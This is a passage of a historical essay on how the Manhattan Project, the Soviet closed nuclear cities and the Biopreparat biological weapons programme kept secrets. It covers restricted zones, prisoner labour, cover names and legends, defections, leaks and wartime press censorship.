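Isolation drove some workers away. A fifth of those who resigned from construction jobs at Hanford blamed the working or living conditions, while only 2 per cent complained about wages. Robert Bubenzer, a production supervisor there, recalled barbed wire, heavy drinking and nervous breakdowns, and said the camp was "almost like being in prison". Guards separated men from women, sometimes even husbands from wives. If workers are free to quit, making a site more remote and restrictive can increase the number of former employees who can talk about it.

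Employees leaving the project received a security lecture and a reminder that the Espionage Act made disclosure a crime. The Army had little control over where civilians went next, but more over where its soldiers went. In February 1943 Groves asked for a military police unit for Los Alamos whose members could later serve overseas, but not in Europe or Africa, where the Germans might capture and question them.

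### The ten nuclear cities

The Soviet government could control where people went after they left, and did so from the beginning. Most of its ten closed nuclear cities were in the Urals and western Siberia. The dates in the table come from Bukharin.

| Present name | Soviet name | Founded | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | 1946 | Weapon design and assembly |
| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | 1946 | Enriched uranium |
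| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-40, later Chelyabinsk-65 | 1947 | Plutonium and weapon components |
| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | 1947 | Enriched uranium until the late 1950s, then weapon assembly |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | 1949 | Plutonium, enriched uranium and weapon components |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | 1950 | Plutonium |
| Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | 1952 | Weapon assembly |
| Zarechny | Penza-19 | 1955 | Weapon assembly |
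| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | 1956 | Enriched uranium |
| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | 1957 | Weapon design |

Some dates depend on what counts as founding a city. Bukharin and colleagues date Zarechny to 1954, the year before construction began, and Snezhinsk to a government decision made in 1954. The Soviet names were a form of cover that combined the name of a city some distance away with a postal number. By the late 1990s about 750,000 people lived in the ten cities.

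Planners put the cities in thick forest deep inside the country to hide them from spies and to help them survive an atomic attack. At Zheleznogorsk they built the plutonium plant inside a mountain. The government also banned military and civilian flights over its critical nuclear sites. According to Bukharin, the first aircraft to fly over the Ozersk complex was the American U-2 spy plane that Soviet forces shot down soon afterwards, on 1 May 1960.

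Secrecy also determined where Ozersk was built. Planners had first proposed a remote site near the Ufa River for the plutonium complex, where the reactors would have needed cooling towers. In a letter to Beria on 14 November 1945, Kurchatov warned that the water in the towers would reach about 80°C and produce large clouds of steam, especially in winter. He proposed building beside Lake Kyzyltash, a big lake whose water could cool the reactors without towers.

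Someone had objected that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake. Kurchatov was unconvinced because that part of the Urals has many lakes of similar shape. His reasoning was sound for the reconnaissance of the time, because a reactor on the shore would not change how the lake looked, while a column of steam over an empty forest would reveal a heat source below. Beria's committee accepted the move.

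The new site, chosen to look like untouched countryside from the air, also lay at the head of the Techa River, which flows out of Lake Kyzyltash past a string of villages. According to Bukharin and colleagues, between the end of 1948 and 1956 the plant discharged 78 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the river, containing 2.75 million curies of radioactivity (one curie is roughly the activity of a gram of radium). Until 1951, plant managers thought they were releasing much less, because they did not know that a process for cleaning the waste was failing. Kurchatov's letter was about steam, and it would be unfair to blame his choice of lake for everything that later went into the river.

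### The fences at Sarov

In April 1946, the Soviet government chose Sarov, a small town around a former monastery about 400 kilometres from Moscow, for the laboratory that would design its atomic bomb. Security forces began work on the perimeter in the summer of 1947. That year officials removed the name Sarov from all maps and documents, and by 1948 the town was completely cut off.

A double fence surrounded Sarov's restricted area of 232 square kilometres. The town took up about an eighth of this, and much of the rest was forest. Staff designed, assembled and tested weapon parts in technical areas scattered across the restricted area. Each technical area had its own double or triple fence and armed patrols, so a shopkeeper could live in the town for years without entering a laboratory.

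Sarov's restricted area was about the same size as its American counterparts. Los Alamos covered 54,000 acres (about 219 square kilometres) and Oak Ridge 59,000 (about 239). But Sarov had more guards than Los Alamos. A decree Stalin signed in 1947 assigned it 1,400, while the military police unit at Los Alamos had about 500 enlisted men at the end of 1946.

The greatest difference was outside the fence, where the Soviet government surrounded each closed city with a regime zone, a belt of land where every resident needed a permit and a passport. Non-residents could not stay overnight, hunt, or gather mushrooms and berries there. Officials barred former criminals and other people they considered undesirable from living in the zone.

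The rules about mushrooms made sense as a defence against spies, because someone watching a secret plant needs somewhere to sleep and an innocent reason for walking in the woods. The regime zone took away both and made any stranger a matter for the police. Army intelligence agents could watch Santa Fe, near Los Alamos, but they could not forbid Americans to spend the night there.

### A resident's life

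The Communist Party and the government controlled recruitment to the closed cities, and scientists and engineers could not apply for jobs there themselves. Candidates went through what Bukharin calls double selection. Someone already in the programme had to recommend them, and the secret police, later called the KGB, then investigated their backgrounds. The recommendation was probably a useful check in itself, since anyone who vouched for a future spy would have had to justify doing so.

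On arrival, newcomers received security instruction and signed a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement covered the city, its plant, the names of nearby towns, rivers and lakes, the routes into the area, and anything else that might help someone find the city. Officials encouraged residents to write to and see few people outside. Censors read all their letters, and personal telephone calls to the outside world were forbidden. Los Alamos, by comparison, monitored only some long-distance calls.

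In the early years, residents could leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* describes the procedure. Officials took away specialists' passports. Anyone who wanted to leave had to submit documents proving the need for the trip, give a route, and sign another secrecy pledge. The head of security had to approve each trip, and his officers checked how long it lasted.

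Residents also had to assume they were being watched inside the city. Yuli Khariton, Sarov's chief weapon designer, recalled that "Beria's people were everywhere". The authorities did not trust even typists, so scientists wrote their reports by hand, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017). Information was also compartmentalized. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov visited in 1949, a colleague advised him to learn as little as possible about matters that did not concern him, and added that Khariton "has taken on the burden of knowing it all". Los Alamos had allowed freer talk inside its fence, but Soviet security chiefs wanted to restrict talk inside the fence as well.

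By 1954 the rules had loosened enough that the directors of the plants and laboratories could, with the KGB's agreement, let selected workers leave for holidays, medical treatment or study. Travellers still needed approval for their routes. Management paid people an extra half-month's salary if they spent their holiday inside the city, which suggests that trips outside were still considered a risk.

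In 1957 all residents received passes that let them out for a day. Bukharin writes that they could use the passes whenever they liked, but Gateway to Russia reports that at first they could go out once a week and could lose the pass for three months if they came back late. By then the Soviet Union had a credible nuclear force, so a resident who revealed a secret could do less damage than in 1948.

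### The builders

Many of the people who built the closed cities were prisoners. At least 15 of the Gulag's 114 camps supplied labour for nuclear construction, and those 15 held about 100,000 people in 1950. In late 1947, more than 20,000 prisoners were working at Ozersk and about 10,000 at Sarov. Zheleznogorsk had over 27,000 in 1953.

Prisoners are easy to confine while they work, but most eventually go free. The secret police therefore sent only prisoners serving at least five years who had at least three years left. Officials also had orders to use only prisoners they considered trustworthy, which ruled out political prisoners, Germans, Ukrainians and people from the Baltic states, though the camps did not follow these orders strictly.

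When the construction was done, the prisoners finished their sentences at Vorkuta, a group of camps in the far north known for terrible conditions. After their release, officials sent them to remote parts of the north or to Central Asia. The government first let some of them return to central Russia in 1955. Bukharin quotes a Russian journalist who wrote that word spread through the camps that a nuclear assignment was "effectively the same as a death sentence".

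This was a cruel solution to the problem that Groves had at Hanford. Tens of thousands of builders knew where the plants were and what the buildings looked like. The Soviet government kept them from speaking to anyone outside until they were thousands of kilometres away and their knowledge was several years old. It could not keep the secret from other prisoners, as the rumour about death sentences shows, but a foreign intelligence officer had little chance of meeting anyone at Vorkuta.

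Soldiers made up another large part of the construction force. When they finished their service, they signed a 25-year pledge of silence. The government also told the secret police to hire them as civilians on other special projects, which would keep them inside the system. Foreign specialists were harder to keep, and the programme had to plan for its German scientists going home.

The historian Asif Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the closed cities took both their physical isolation and their deliberately obscure language from the Gulag. The presence of prisoners at many of the sites supports him, as does the role of Beria, whose secret police ran the camps and provided many of the programme's managers. But Los Alamos had a fence, a censor and a postal box number although it had no Gulag to copy, so secrecy alone can account for those features. The Gulag better explains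 how the Soviet government found so many workers it could lock up, and why its officials thought it normal to decide where people lived after their work was finished.

### Why residents accepted the fence

The free residents lived much better than the prisoners, and in time better than most Soviet citizens. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Sarov, called the nuclear sites a "white archipelago", in contrast to the archipelago of prison camps. He remembered very large salaries, and food and goods that the rest of the country did not have. According to Gateway to Russia, workers in closed towns earned 15 to 20 per cent more than others and had better healthcare.

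Ozersk had poor housing and widespread alcoholism in its early years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which draws on *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown's comparison of Ozersk with Richland. After Stalin's death in 1953, the government built new apartments, shops and cinemas. Residents had a five-day working week and their own holiday resorts, and at one point they owned between two and twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen.

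Some residents also liked the fence. One man who grew up in Ozersk remembered his shock at seeing a beggar for the first time, at the age of six, on a trip to another city. Another resident said he was proud that the state trusted people like him enough to let them live there. In polls in 1989 and 1999, residents chose to keep Ozersk closed, and half of its nuclear scientists said they would refuse to stay if it opened.

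These votes are weaker evidence of contentment than they seem. Officials had selected the original residents for loyalty, and many of the people who disliked the place had presumably left once they could. By 1999 the Russian economy was also so weak that a guarded town had obvious attractions, and Bukharin and colleagues report that residents valued the fence as protection against crime. The votes also don't measure how residents felt in 1950, when officials did not ask for their views.

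Still, the privileges probably helped keep secrets. A worker who talked could lose a good apartment and access to well-stocked shops as well as his freedom, and so could his family. Fewer people would have wanted to leave, which kept down the number of former residents living elsewhere. At Hanford, harsh conditions had the opposite effect.

### The explosion of 1957

On 29 September 1957 a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded at the Ozersk complex after its cooling system failed. The chemical explosion released some 20 million curies of radioactivity. Bukharin and colleagues estimate that it contaminated between 15,000 and 23,000 square kilometres with at least a tenth of a curie of radioactive strontium per square kilometre. That is at least 75 times the size of the restricted area at Ozersk, which covered about 200 square kilometres.

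Hiding the accident required control of the surrounding countryside. Over about the next two years, officials moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated villages without telling them the real reason. Newspapers could not report the accident, and the city where it had happened did not officially exist. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, described the disaster in *New Scientist*. The Soviet government publicly acknowledged it only in 1989, almost 32 years after the explosion. By then the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had forced Soviet censors to allow more open discussion of the nuclear industry.

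The villagers knew that soldiers had moved them and destroyed their homes, but they could not easily find out why, compare their experience with that of people in other districts, or publish what they knew. To prevent this, the government relied on its control of the press and on people's fear of asking questions. The fence around Ozersk did little to stop them.

### After the secret was out

The American towns loosened their restrictions quickly after August 1945, but not all at once. Two days after Hiroshima, reporters from all over the country were arriving at Oak Ridge. According to the National Park Service's *(H)our History Lesson*, which reprints a Knoxville newspaper's account, armed military police still guarded the gates and escorted the reporters to a press building. At Los Alamos, mail censorship ended shortly after the war, and within months residents could travel freely and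 invite outsiders in.

The physical barriers lasted longer. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, when the Atomic Energy Commission took over Los Alamos in 1947, it kept the fence around the town and replaced the soldiers at the gates with civilian guards. Oak Ridge opened its town gates in 1949 and Los Alamos in 1957. The laboratories and plants kept their own fences, and their staff still needed clearances.

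An open society could thus keep guarded workplaces in peacetime, but restrictions on people's private lives were much harder to maintain. The Army had justified mail censorship as a military necessity for people under its jurisdiction, which would have been a hard argument to make about a schoolteacher at Los Alamos in 1950. Scientists could also resign and take university jobs, so even a director who wanted to keep the wartime rules would have risked losing staff.

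The Soviet government also eased some of its controls. The harshest limits on leaving the closed cities lasted about ten years, and residents got day passes in the same year that Los Alamos opened its gates. But until the last years of the Soviet Union, the government kept the cities off public maps and could punish people who spoke about them. Nadezhda Kutepova, who was born in Ozersk, visited her grandmother in the summers of the 1970s and 1980s. Her parents told her never to say where she came from and to get away from anyone who asked.

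Russia acknowledged its nuclear cities in 1992, and they now appear on maps, but they stayed closed. In January 2021 the country had 38 closed towns, including all ten nuclear cities, and even Russian citizens needed a permit and a good reason to enter.

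## Cover stories, code names and false identities

Anyone who passes a guarded fence can tell that someone is hiding something, and people who get no explanation tend to keep looking for one. A project therefore needs a cover, which is a false but believable account of what a person, firm or place is doing. People who accept this account may stop looking.

The Los Alamos censors relied mostly on silence. They could cut details from letters, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that parents still wanted to know what their children were working on and why their letters were so secretive. Nadezhda Kutepova's parents in Ozersk also relied on silence, telling her to get away from anyone who asked where she came from. Running away would make her more memorable than naming a nearby city.

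Cover stories bring their own risks, because everyone has to tell the same story and a listener who catches a lie learns that there is something worth hiding.

### Names for organisations

The simplest cover is a dull name. The Army first considered calling its bomb project the Laboratory for the Development of Substitute Materials, but Groves objected that the name would make people curious. Army engineer districts were usually named after cities, so "Manhattan Engineer District" sounded like one more of them. The British called their programme Tube Alloys, which suggested useful but boring work on metal pipes. Unlike "Manhattan", which revealed almost nothing about the work, this name gave a false description of it. A typist could believe that description, but a metallurgist might have asked which alloys the project was studying.

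The name of the Soviet nuclear programme's Ministry of Medium Machine Building was better cover because another defence ministry had a similar one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) shows a Ministry of General Machine Building among the defence ministries, responsible for strategic missiles. Nobody could have told from the two names which ministry made the warheads and which made the rockets.

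Groves also used a cover name inside the Army. Major John Lansdale ran a counterintelligence group for the project from the Pentagon. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the group worked under cover of the Investigation Review Branch, which he headed. He asked each regional command to choose an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the commanding general. A branch with that name could presumably collect files on people without anyone asking which project they worked for.

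The organisations could not use any of these names to explain what they bought or built. Representative Engel noticed the sums under the heading "Manhattan" because they kept growing, which a duller heading would not have changed.

### Places, people and vehicles

The closed cities' postbox names, such as Arzamas-16 for Sarov, let people address a letter or fill in a form without revealing where the city was, but gave them no account of what the city did. According to Bukharin, the numbers stayed in use until the early 1990s. Soviet readers who knew the convention could probably guess from the number alone that the place was secret.

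The KGB set up a Department K in Moscow and "K" units in the regions, which worked with each nuclear facility on a cover story to hide its real mission. Sharing the job made sense because a plant's managers knew what outsiders could see of it, such as its deliveries and its workers' trades, while the KGB knew more about what foreign intelligence officers looked for. The units also checked how well the facilities protected information, so they could notice when a story no longer matched what was visible.

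The Manhattan Project gave some of its best-known scientists false names for travel. Niels Bohr became Nicholas Baker, and Enrico Fermi became Henry Farmer. These aliases could fool a hotel clerk or someone reading a passenger list, but not a fellow physicist, who would have recognised either man on sight.

Oppenheimer sent a few of his staff to bars in Santa Fe to let slip a false story that Los Alamos was building an electric rocket. Robert Serber, one of the physicists who went, recalled that they could not get anyone interested. People in Santa Fe already knew that some sort of scientific work was going on and apparently did not need a better explanation. The calutron operators at Oak Ridge, who also got a false account of their work, had more reason to want an explanation because they spent every shift in front of the machines.

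Vehicles could have a cover too. Richard Skancke, a security guard at Los Alamos, helped move materials between the project's sites, often in converted ambulances. Ambulances worked well because people expect them to hurry and seldom ask to look inside.

### Biopreparat

All these covers were fairly thin. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a much more thorough one, under which tens of thousands of people worked for what appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

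The United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969, a few months after Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a right to inspect sites from the British draft. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in April 1972, though its leaders had approved a huge expansion of their own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. Zilinskas writes that they classified this programme even more highly than the nuclear one because the treaty made it illegal.

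Biopreparat, which the Politburo created in 1973 and 1974, was the main organization for the new work. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that biology suited this kind of cover because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and research on treating an infection can help someone trying to spread it. The Soviet Union also had a legitimate reason to hire microbiologists, because it was far behind the West in genetic engineering. A top secret edict ordered the military work in 1971, and in 1974 the government issued an edict to speed up biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

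Estimates of Biopreparat's size differ. Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, later told Congress that it had about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, out of more than 60,000 people in the whole weapons programme (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). *Nuclear blindness* (Davis 1999) puts the Biopreparat system at 52 sites and at least 50,000 people at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 in the Ministry of Defence's own laboratories. The totals for the whole programme are close, so the difference probably comes from which institutes are counted as Biopreparat's. GAO's figure of 60,000 also comes from Alibek, so it is not independent confirmation.

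Sources disagree about how much of Biopreparat's civilian work was real. Davis writes that it never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes a staff split about evenly between new weapons and cures or antidotes, and says that by the 1980s the organisation was responsible for most of the country's biotechnological production. Part of the gap may come from how they define civilian work, since an army that plans to spread a disease also wants a treatment for its own soldiers. Even on Davis's figure, Biopreparat had some real civilian work to show a visitor.

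### A cover for the secrecy itself

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend". *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes an elaborate system that gave every secret activity a peaceful or defensive legend. If an outsider learned that an institute was working with a dangerous virus, the legend was that its scientists were developing a vaccine.

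That story did not explain why a vaccine institute needed so much secrecy, so Biopreparat had a second legend. It was based on a real secret programme called Problem 5, which was meant to defend the country against biological attack and dangerous exotic diseases. The anti-plague system, a Soviet public health agency, did most of this defensive work. A provincial official who became curious about a local Biopreparat institute would hear that its research was defensive and therefore secret. This explained the guards as well as the laboratories, and the official probably felt trusted with a state secret.

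The legend was also hard to disprove, because the scientists on Problem 5, except perhaps for some institute directors, knew nothing about Ferment, the programme to develop weapons against people. They could have vouched honestly for the defensive story. Some also helped the weapons programme, because they had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the military.

Military officers at Biopreparat had false identities. Alibek was an army colonel but never wore his uniform. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), describes how he carried two versions of the internal passport that every Soviet citizen needed, one showing his military rank and the other identifying him as a civilian employee. The headquarters where he worked, a mansion in Moscow, was officially called the Main Directorate of the Council of Soviet Ministers, a name that did not reveal its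 work. The military directorate that supervised the programme was called Post Office Box A-1968.

One day a car with American diplomatic plates stopped opposite the mansion. Several people got out, looked briefly at the fence and drove away, while KGB guards watched from inside. The staff talked about it for days, so they evidently weren't sure their cover would hold.

Alibek also describes how Biopreparat's managers strengthened a cover story. The World Health Organization allowed only two laboratories to keep smallpox virus, one of them an institute in Moscow that had no part in the weapons programme. In the late 1980s Vektor, a Biopreparat institute in Siberia, was already doing weapons research on smallpox. Alibek and his colleagues planned to have the official Soviet collection moved there from Moscow to give Vektor a legitimate reason to possess the virus.

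They also planned to explain their genetic engineering as vaccine research, but Alibek doubted that foreign scientists would believe it. Much of the work used vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine, and he knew it was a poor choice for carrying new vaccines because it can cause bad reactions and there were many alternatives. A virologist might have seen through the story even if it was good enough for a provincial official.

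### How many people knew

According to Zilinskas, most of the scientists, engineers and technicians in the weapons programmes did not know the programmes' ultimate purpose. Nobody has published a reliable count of those who did, but there could have been thousands even if Zilinskas is right. Davis writes that many of the staff held very high clearances that identified them as part of a biological weapons programme.

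The KGB gave people in the secret laboratories a reason to accept the work. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend briefings where KGB officers said the United States was secretly developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. The American programme had in fact ended. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude, but they show that the KGB did not expect the civilian story to satisfy everyone inside and had a different false story for people who knew about the weapons.

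Other employees may have worked things out without a briefing. Alibek never confided in his driver, Slava, who never showed suspicion. But Slava drove him to secret meetings with two armed bodyguards in the car and overheard bits of conversation, and Alibek assumed he had drawn his own conclusions.

### How the cover broke

The cover worked against Western governments for about fifteen years, but they were not searching hard. After 1972, Davis writes, they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their specialists retire. In 1979, the year anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a senior British official still described any biological weapons threat as "nebulous". Western technical experts did not persuade their own governments that the Soviet programme was real until 1989–1991.

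By then they had a witness, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. While visiting France in 1989, he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October, while Zilinskas gives March. Within hours British intelligence had checked his identity and flown him to England. In March 1990 the American and British governments formally asked Moscow to end the programme. Their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it.

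A British and American team made the first foreign visit to Biopreparat's facilities in January 1991. Alibek later testified that the team's hosts hid the evidence as well as they could. He left for the United States in 1992 and gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the organisation. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. The public did not learn Pasechnik's name until a British newspaper published it in 1994.

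Some officials never gave up the cover story. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a former head of the military directorate, told a Russian newspaper that the Sverdlovsk laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax in 1979, for testing vaccines. Alibek says the plant was producing and storing scores of tons of anthrax a year.

### When a cover holds

A large project's cover seems to need a real activity that explains its staff and purchases, few people who know both the cover story and the truth, and no outsiders who can inspect the project. The table compares the three programmes on these conditions.

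| Programme | Real activity to explain it | Few people know both accounts | No outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Partly: war work explained the building, but not the physicists | Mostly met: perhaps 1 per cent knew the purpose | Mostly met: Stimson kept Engel out |
| Soviet nuclear cities | Weak: the official names explained nothing | Doubtful: every resident knew the city was secret | Met on the ground, but not from the air once American spy planes came |
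| Biopreparat | Met: medicines, vaccines and a secret defence programme | Uncertain: most did not know, but thousands may have | Met until January 1991 |

Having a real business behind the cover story probably helped Biopreparat most. Oak Ridge had no ordinary business that could explain a town of 75,000 people, so the Army relied on people's wartime habit of not asking questions. Biopreparat could openly buy fermenters and recruit biologists, much as an AI project hidden inside an ordinary technology company could openly buy computers.

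Limiting the number of people who knew both the cover story and the truth helped, but those who knew both were senior, which made them convincing if they defected. Pasechnik ran an institute, and Alibek had helped to write the cover story. A technician who defected might have described only one laboratory and a suspicion about it.

Civilian cover also made defection and inspection harder to prevent. Unlike a bomb designer from Sarov, the director of a pharmaceutical institute had ordinary reasons to visit Paris. Once foreign governments were suspicious, an institute that claimed to make medicines had no good reason to refuse them a visit. The Ministry of Defence could refuse on military grounds, and in 2014 Leitenberg reported that the ministry's three main biological laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

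## Leaks, press censorship and clues left by silence

Compartments, fences and cover stories depend on people keeping quiet, and many people on the Manhattan Project did not. Yet Byron Price, who ran the wartime Office of Censorship, called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network traces the remark to the New York Times of 9 August 1945. Price's job was to keep secrets out of newspapers and off the radio, and he largely succeeded. The Army's security officers also had to worry about letters, conversations and spies, and they were much busier than his remark suggests.

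### What the Army counted

The Army's 36-volume internal history of the project includes a tally of security cases, which the government declassified in 2014. The table gives the totals the Federation of American Scientists found there, with descriptions drawn partly from the National Counterintelligence Center.

| Type of case | Number | What agents were looking into |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and "loose talk" | over 1,500 | Project information reaching someone unauthorised |
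| Handling violations corrected | over 1,200 | Breaches of the rules for classified material |
| Subversion | over 1,000 | Mostly doubts about an employee's loyalty |
| Suspected sabotage | about 200 | Breakdowns, fires and accidents with no obvious cause |
| Suspected espionage | about 100 | Signs that someone was working for a foreign power |

These numbers measure how much the agents investigated, which is only loosely related to how much information escaped. None of the sabotage cases definitely led to an enemy agent. In one of the more suspicious cases, someone had driven nails through the rubber coverings of power cables at an Oak Ridge enrichment plant, and investigators blamed disgruntled employees.

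The leak count begins in September 1943. If it runs to the end of the war, agents opened about two cases a day, or one for every 320 or so people who worked on the project. That low rate probably means that most loose talk never reached a security officer, though it could mean that the workforce was remarkably discreet.

The count is least useful for espionage, because spies try not to be noticed. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the internal history from 1944, according to which prompt action had stopped "any substantial amount of Project information" from getting out. But Soviet agents were passing information from inside the project, and counterintelligence officers did not learn about those at Los Alamos until the late summer of 1945.

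Most of the leaks they did find came from carelessness or ignorance. A young secretary at Oak Ridge wrote to her uncle that the war would soon be over, once "the product" was finished. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF*, she left the letter on a bus, someone found it, and she lost her job. Offenders usually received only a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act.

### A sermon, a holiday and a radio script

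In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, which they contrasted with the infinitely greater power of God. Security agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. The pamphlet's writer would not have needed an informant, because in August 1941 the New York Times had printed a claim that a ten-pound uranium-235 bomb would blast a hole twenty-five miles across.

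John Raper, a columnist for the Cleveland Press, found the story while on holiday in New Mexico. His article of 13 March 1944, headlined "Forbidden City", described a fenced town of 5,000 to 6,000 people at Los Alamos, guarded by soldiers and run by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the "Second Einstein". Raper reported rumours of huge explosions and local guesses about the work, including poison gas and a beam that would stop the engines of German planes.

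Wellerstein, who reprints the article, considers it the worst of the project's press leaks, although Raper did not know what the town was for. A spy could have ignored the beam and noticed that a theoretical physicist ran a secret laboratory that tested explosives.

The commander at Los Alamos, Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, told Groves that rumours were common because thousands of local builders had worked there and the staff went into town to shop. His head of security thought Raper had combined gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*, and that nobody could have prevented it. Groves stopped other publications from following up the story. He also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

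Groves thought a radio programme was potentially the most damaging leak. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) reprints the account from his memoirs. A scientist outside the project had picked up an inkling of the work, probably from project scientists at a large laboratory in his city. A friend of his then wrote a network news reporter a script about the possibilities of an atomic explosion. The reporter was travelling and read it on air in good faith from a small local station, where apparently nobody had checked it against the censorship rules. No one involved seems to have meant to reveal a secret, and most probably did not know there was one.

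### Asking editors not to print

That station violated a voluntary code, not a law. Since January 1942, the Office of Censorship had issued codes listing subjects it asked American newspapers and broadcasters to avoid. It could rebuke editors who ignored the codes but could not fine them. Price, a former Associated Press editor, relied on their patriotism.

For more than a year he did not know that the atomic project existed. According to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017), officials told his office about it on 30 March 1943 because reporters were starting to mention the construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Days later the British government released the news that saboteurs had blown up a heavy-water plant in Norway. Heavy water is useful in some nuclear reactors, and the New York Times explained that it might help release the energy of the atom.

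Vannevar Bush had already proposed adding atomic energy to the codes. Groves resisted because every editor who read a list of forbidden words would learn what the government was interested in. Price's assistant director, Nathaniel Howard, insisted that nothing else would keep the subject out of the press, and Groves reluctantly agreed.

On 28 June 1943 Price sent a confidential note to some 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. He asked them not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, fission, or military uses of heavy water and cyclotrons, machines that physicists used to smash atoms. He also listed several elements, including uranium and some that Groves's staff had added as decoys.

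The National Counterintelligence Center's version of the list includes plutonium, which would have been a serious blunder, since the discovery of plutonium was itself a secret. The New York Review of Science Fiction and McDaniel's (1972) history of the Office of Censorship, *The war on words*, both have "polonium" instead, which is almost certainly correct.

McDaniel thinks thousands of people could have guessed that the project was important just from reading the censors' warnings. Groves had foreseen this risk, but he later called the note to editors "absolutely essential". Editors learned from it that atomic energy had some military use, which many had read about before the war, but not where the plants were or how far the work had got. If they hadn't received it, any of them might have printed a speculative article without realising that it mattered.

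The censors let local newspapers print some news about the big plants. Thousands of families had lost their land or taken jobs there, so complete silence would have made people more curious. Knoxville's newspapers could print social notes about Oak Ridge, and papers near Hanford could report the court cases over land, as long as they did not explain what either place was for. Los Alamos was smaller and more isolated, and Groves tried to keep it out of the news altogether.

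Press censorship was leaky. Project staff reviewed about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, and by September 1944 they had listed 77 violations. Late in 1943, a Washington Post columnist reported that a Senate committee would investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. Around the same time, several Tennessee newspapers quoted a general who said the Oak Ridge works was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. Price's office got both stories withdrawn before they spread widely, but many people had already read them.

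Fiction was harder to police because Price's note had not mentioned it. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a secret agent sent to destroy an atomic bomb. Its technical passages came almost word for word from letters by the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, who had studied at MIT and followed the subject closely. Counterintelligence agents questioned both men, monitored Cartmill's mail and got his postman to interview him.

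Everything in "Deadline" was public knowledge. But the project's security chief at Oak Ridge, after consulting his own experts, objected to a magazine collecting it all in one place and sent Campbell a stern warning. His objection was reasonable, because a reader could learn from the story in an evening what might otherwise have taken weeks in a library.

### Money without a debate

Censorship could not hide the project's budget from Congress, which voted on it. At first the Army paid for the work from a general engineering fund. But by early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next financial year, more than officials thought they could get without telling any members of Congress what it was for.

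On 18 February, Roosevelt had Secretary of War Stimson, Bush and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, explain the bomb to the Speaker of the House and the House leaders of both parties. In June officials briefed four senators. These seven of the 531 members of Congress promised to steer the money through committee without discussion of its purpose. Most of their colleagues accepted their word that the work was secret and necessary.

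Representative Engel dropped his threat to attack the budget only after Stimson promised him a visit to some of the project's outlying installations. In May 1945 he and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back willing to support the budget. By then officials had let at least twelve members of Congress in on part of the secret, and Stimson expected more to ask.

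Members of Congress could also reveal sensitive information in debate. Shortly before the bombing of Hiroshima, a congressman discussing an appropriations bill remarked on the importance of Hanford. A newspaper found the remark in the Congressional Record and reprinted it without comment. Groves always suspected that the editors did this to show him the gaps in his rules.

### What the missing papers revealed

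Readers could notice when censorship made a subject disappear from print. Physicists had begun to censor themselves before the United States entered the war. In 1939 refugee scientists asked their American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission, but most declined. They became more willing after war broke out in Europe, and from April 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most of them to hold back sensitive papers.

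Journals could help by accepting papers and delaying their publication. In *Secrets*, Bernstein describes how Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley submitted its discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review*, which published the details only after the war, in 1946, with a note that the group had voluntarily withheld them. The original submission date protected the group's claim to have been first, so the researchers lost less by waiting.

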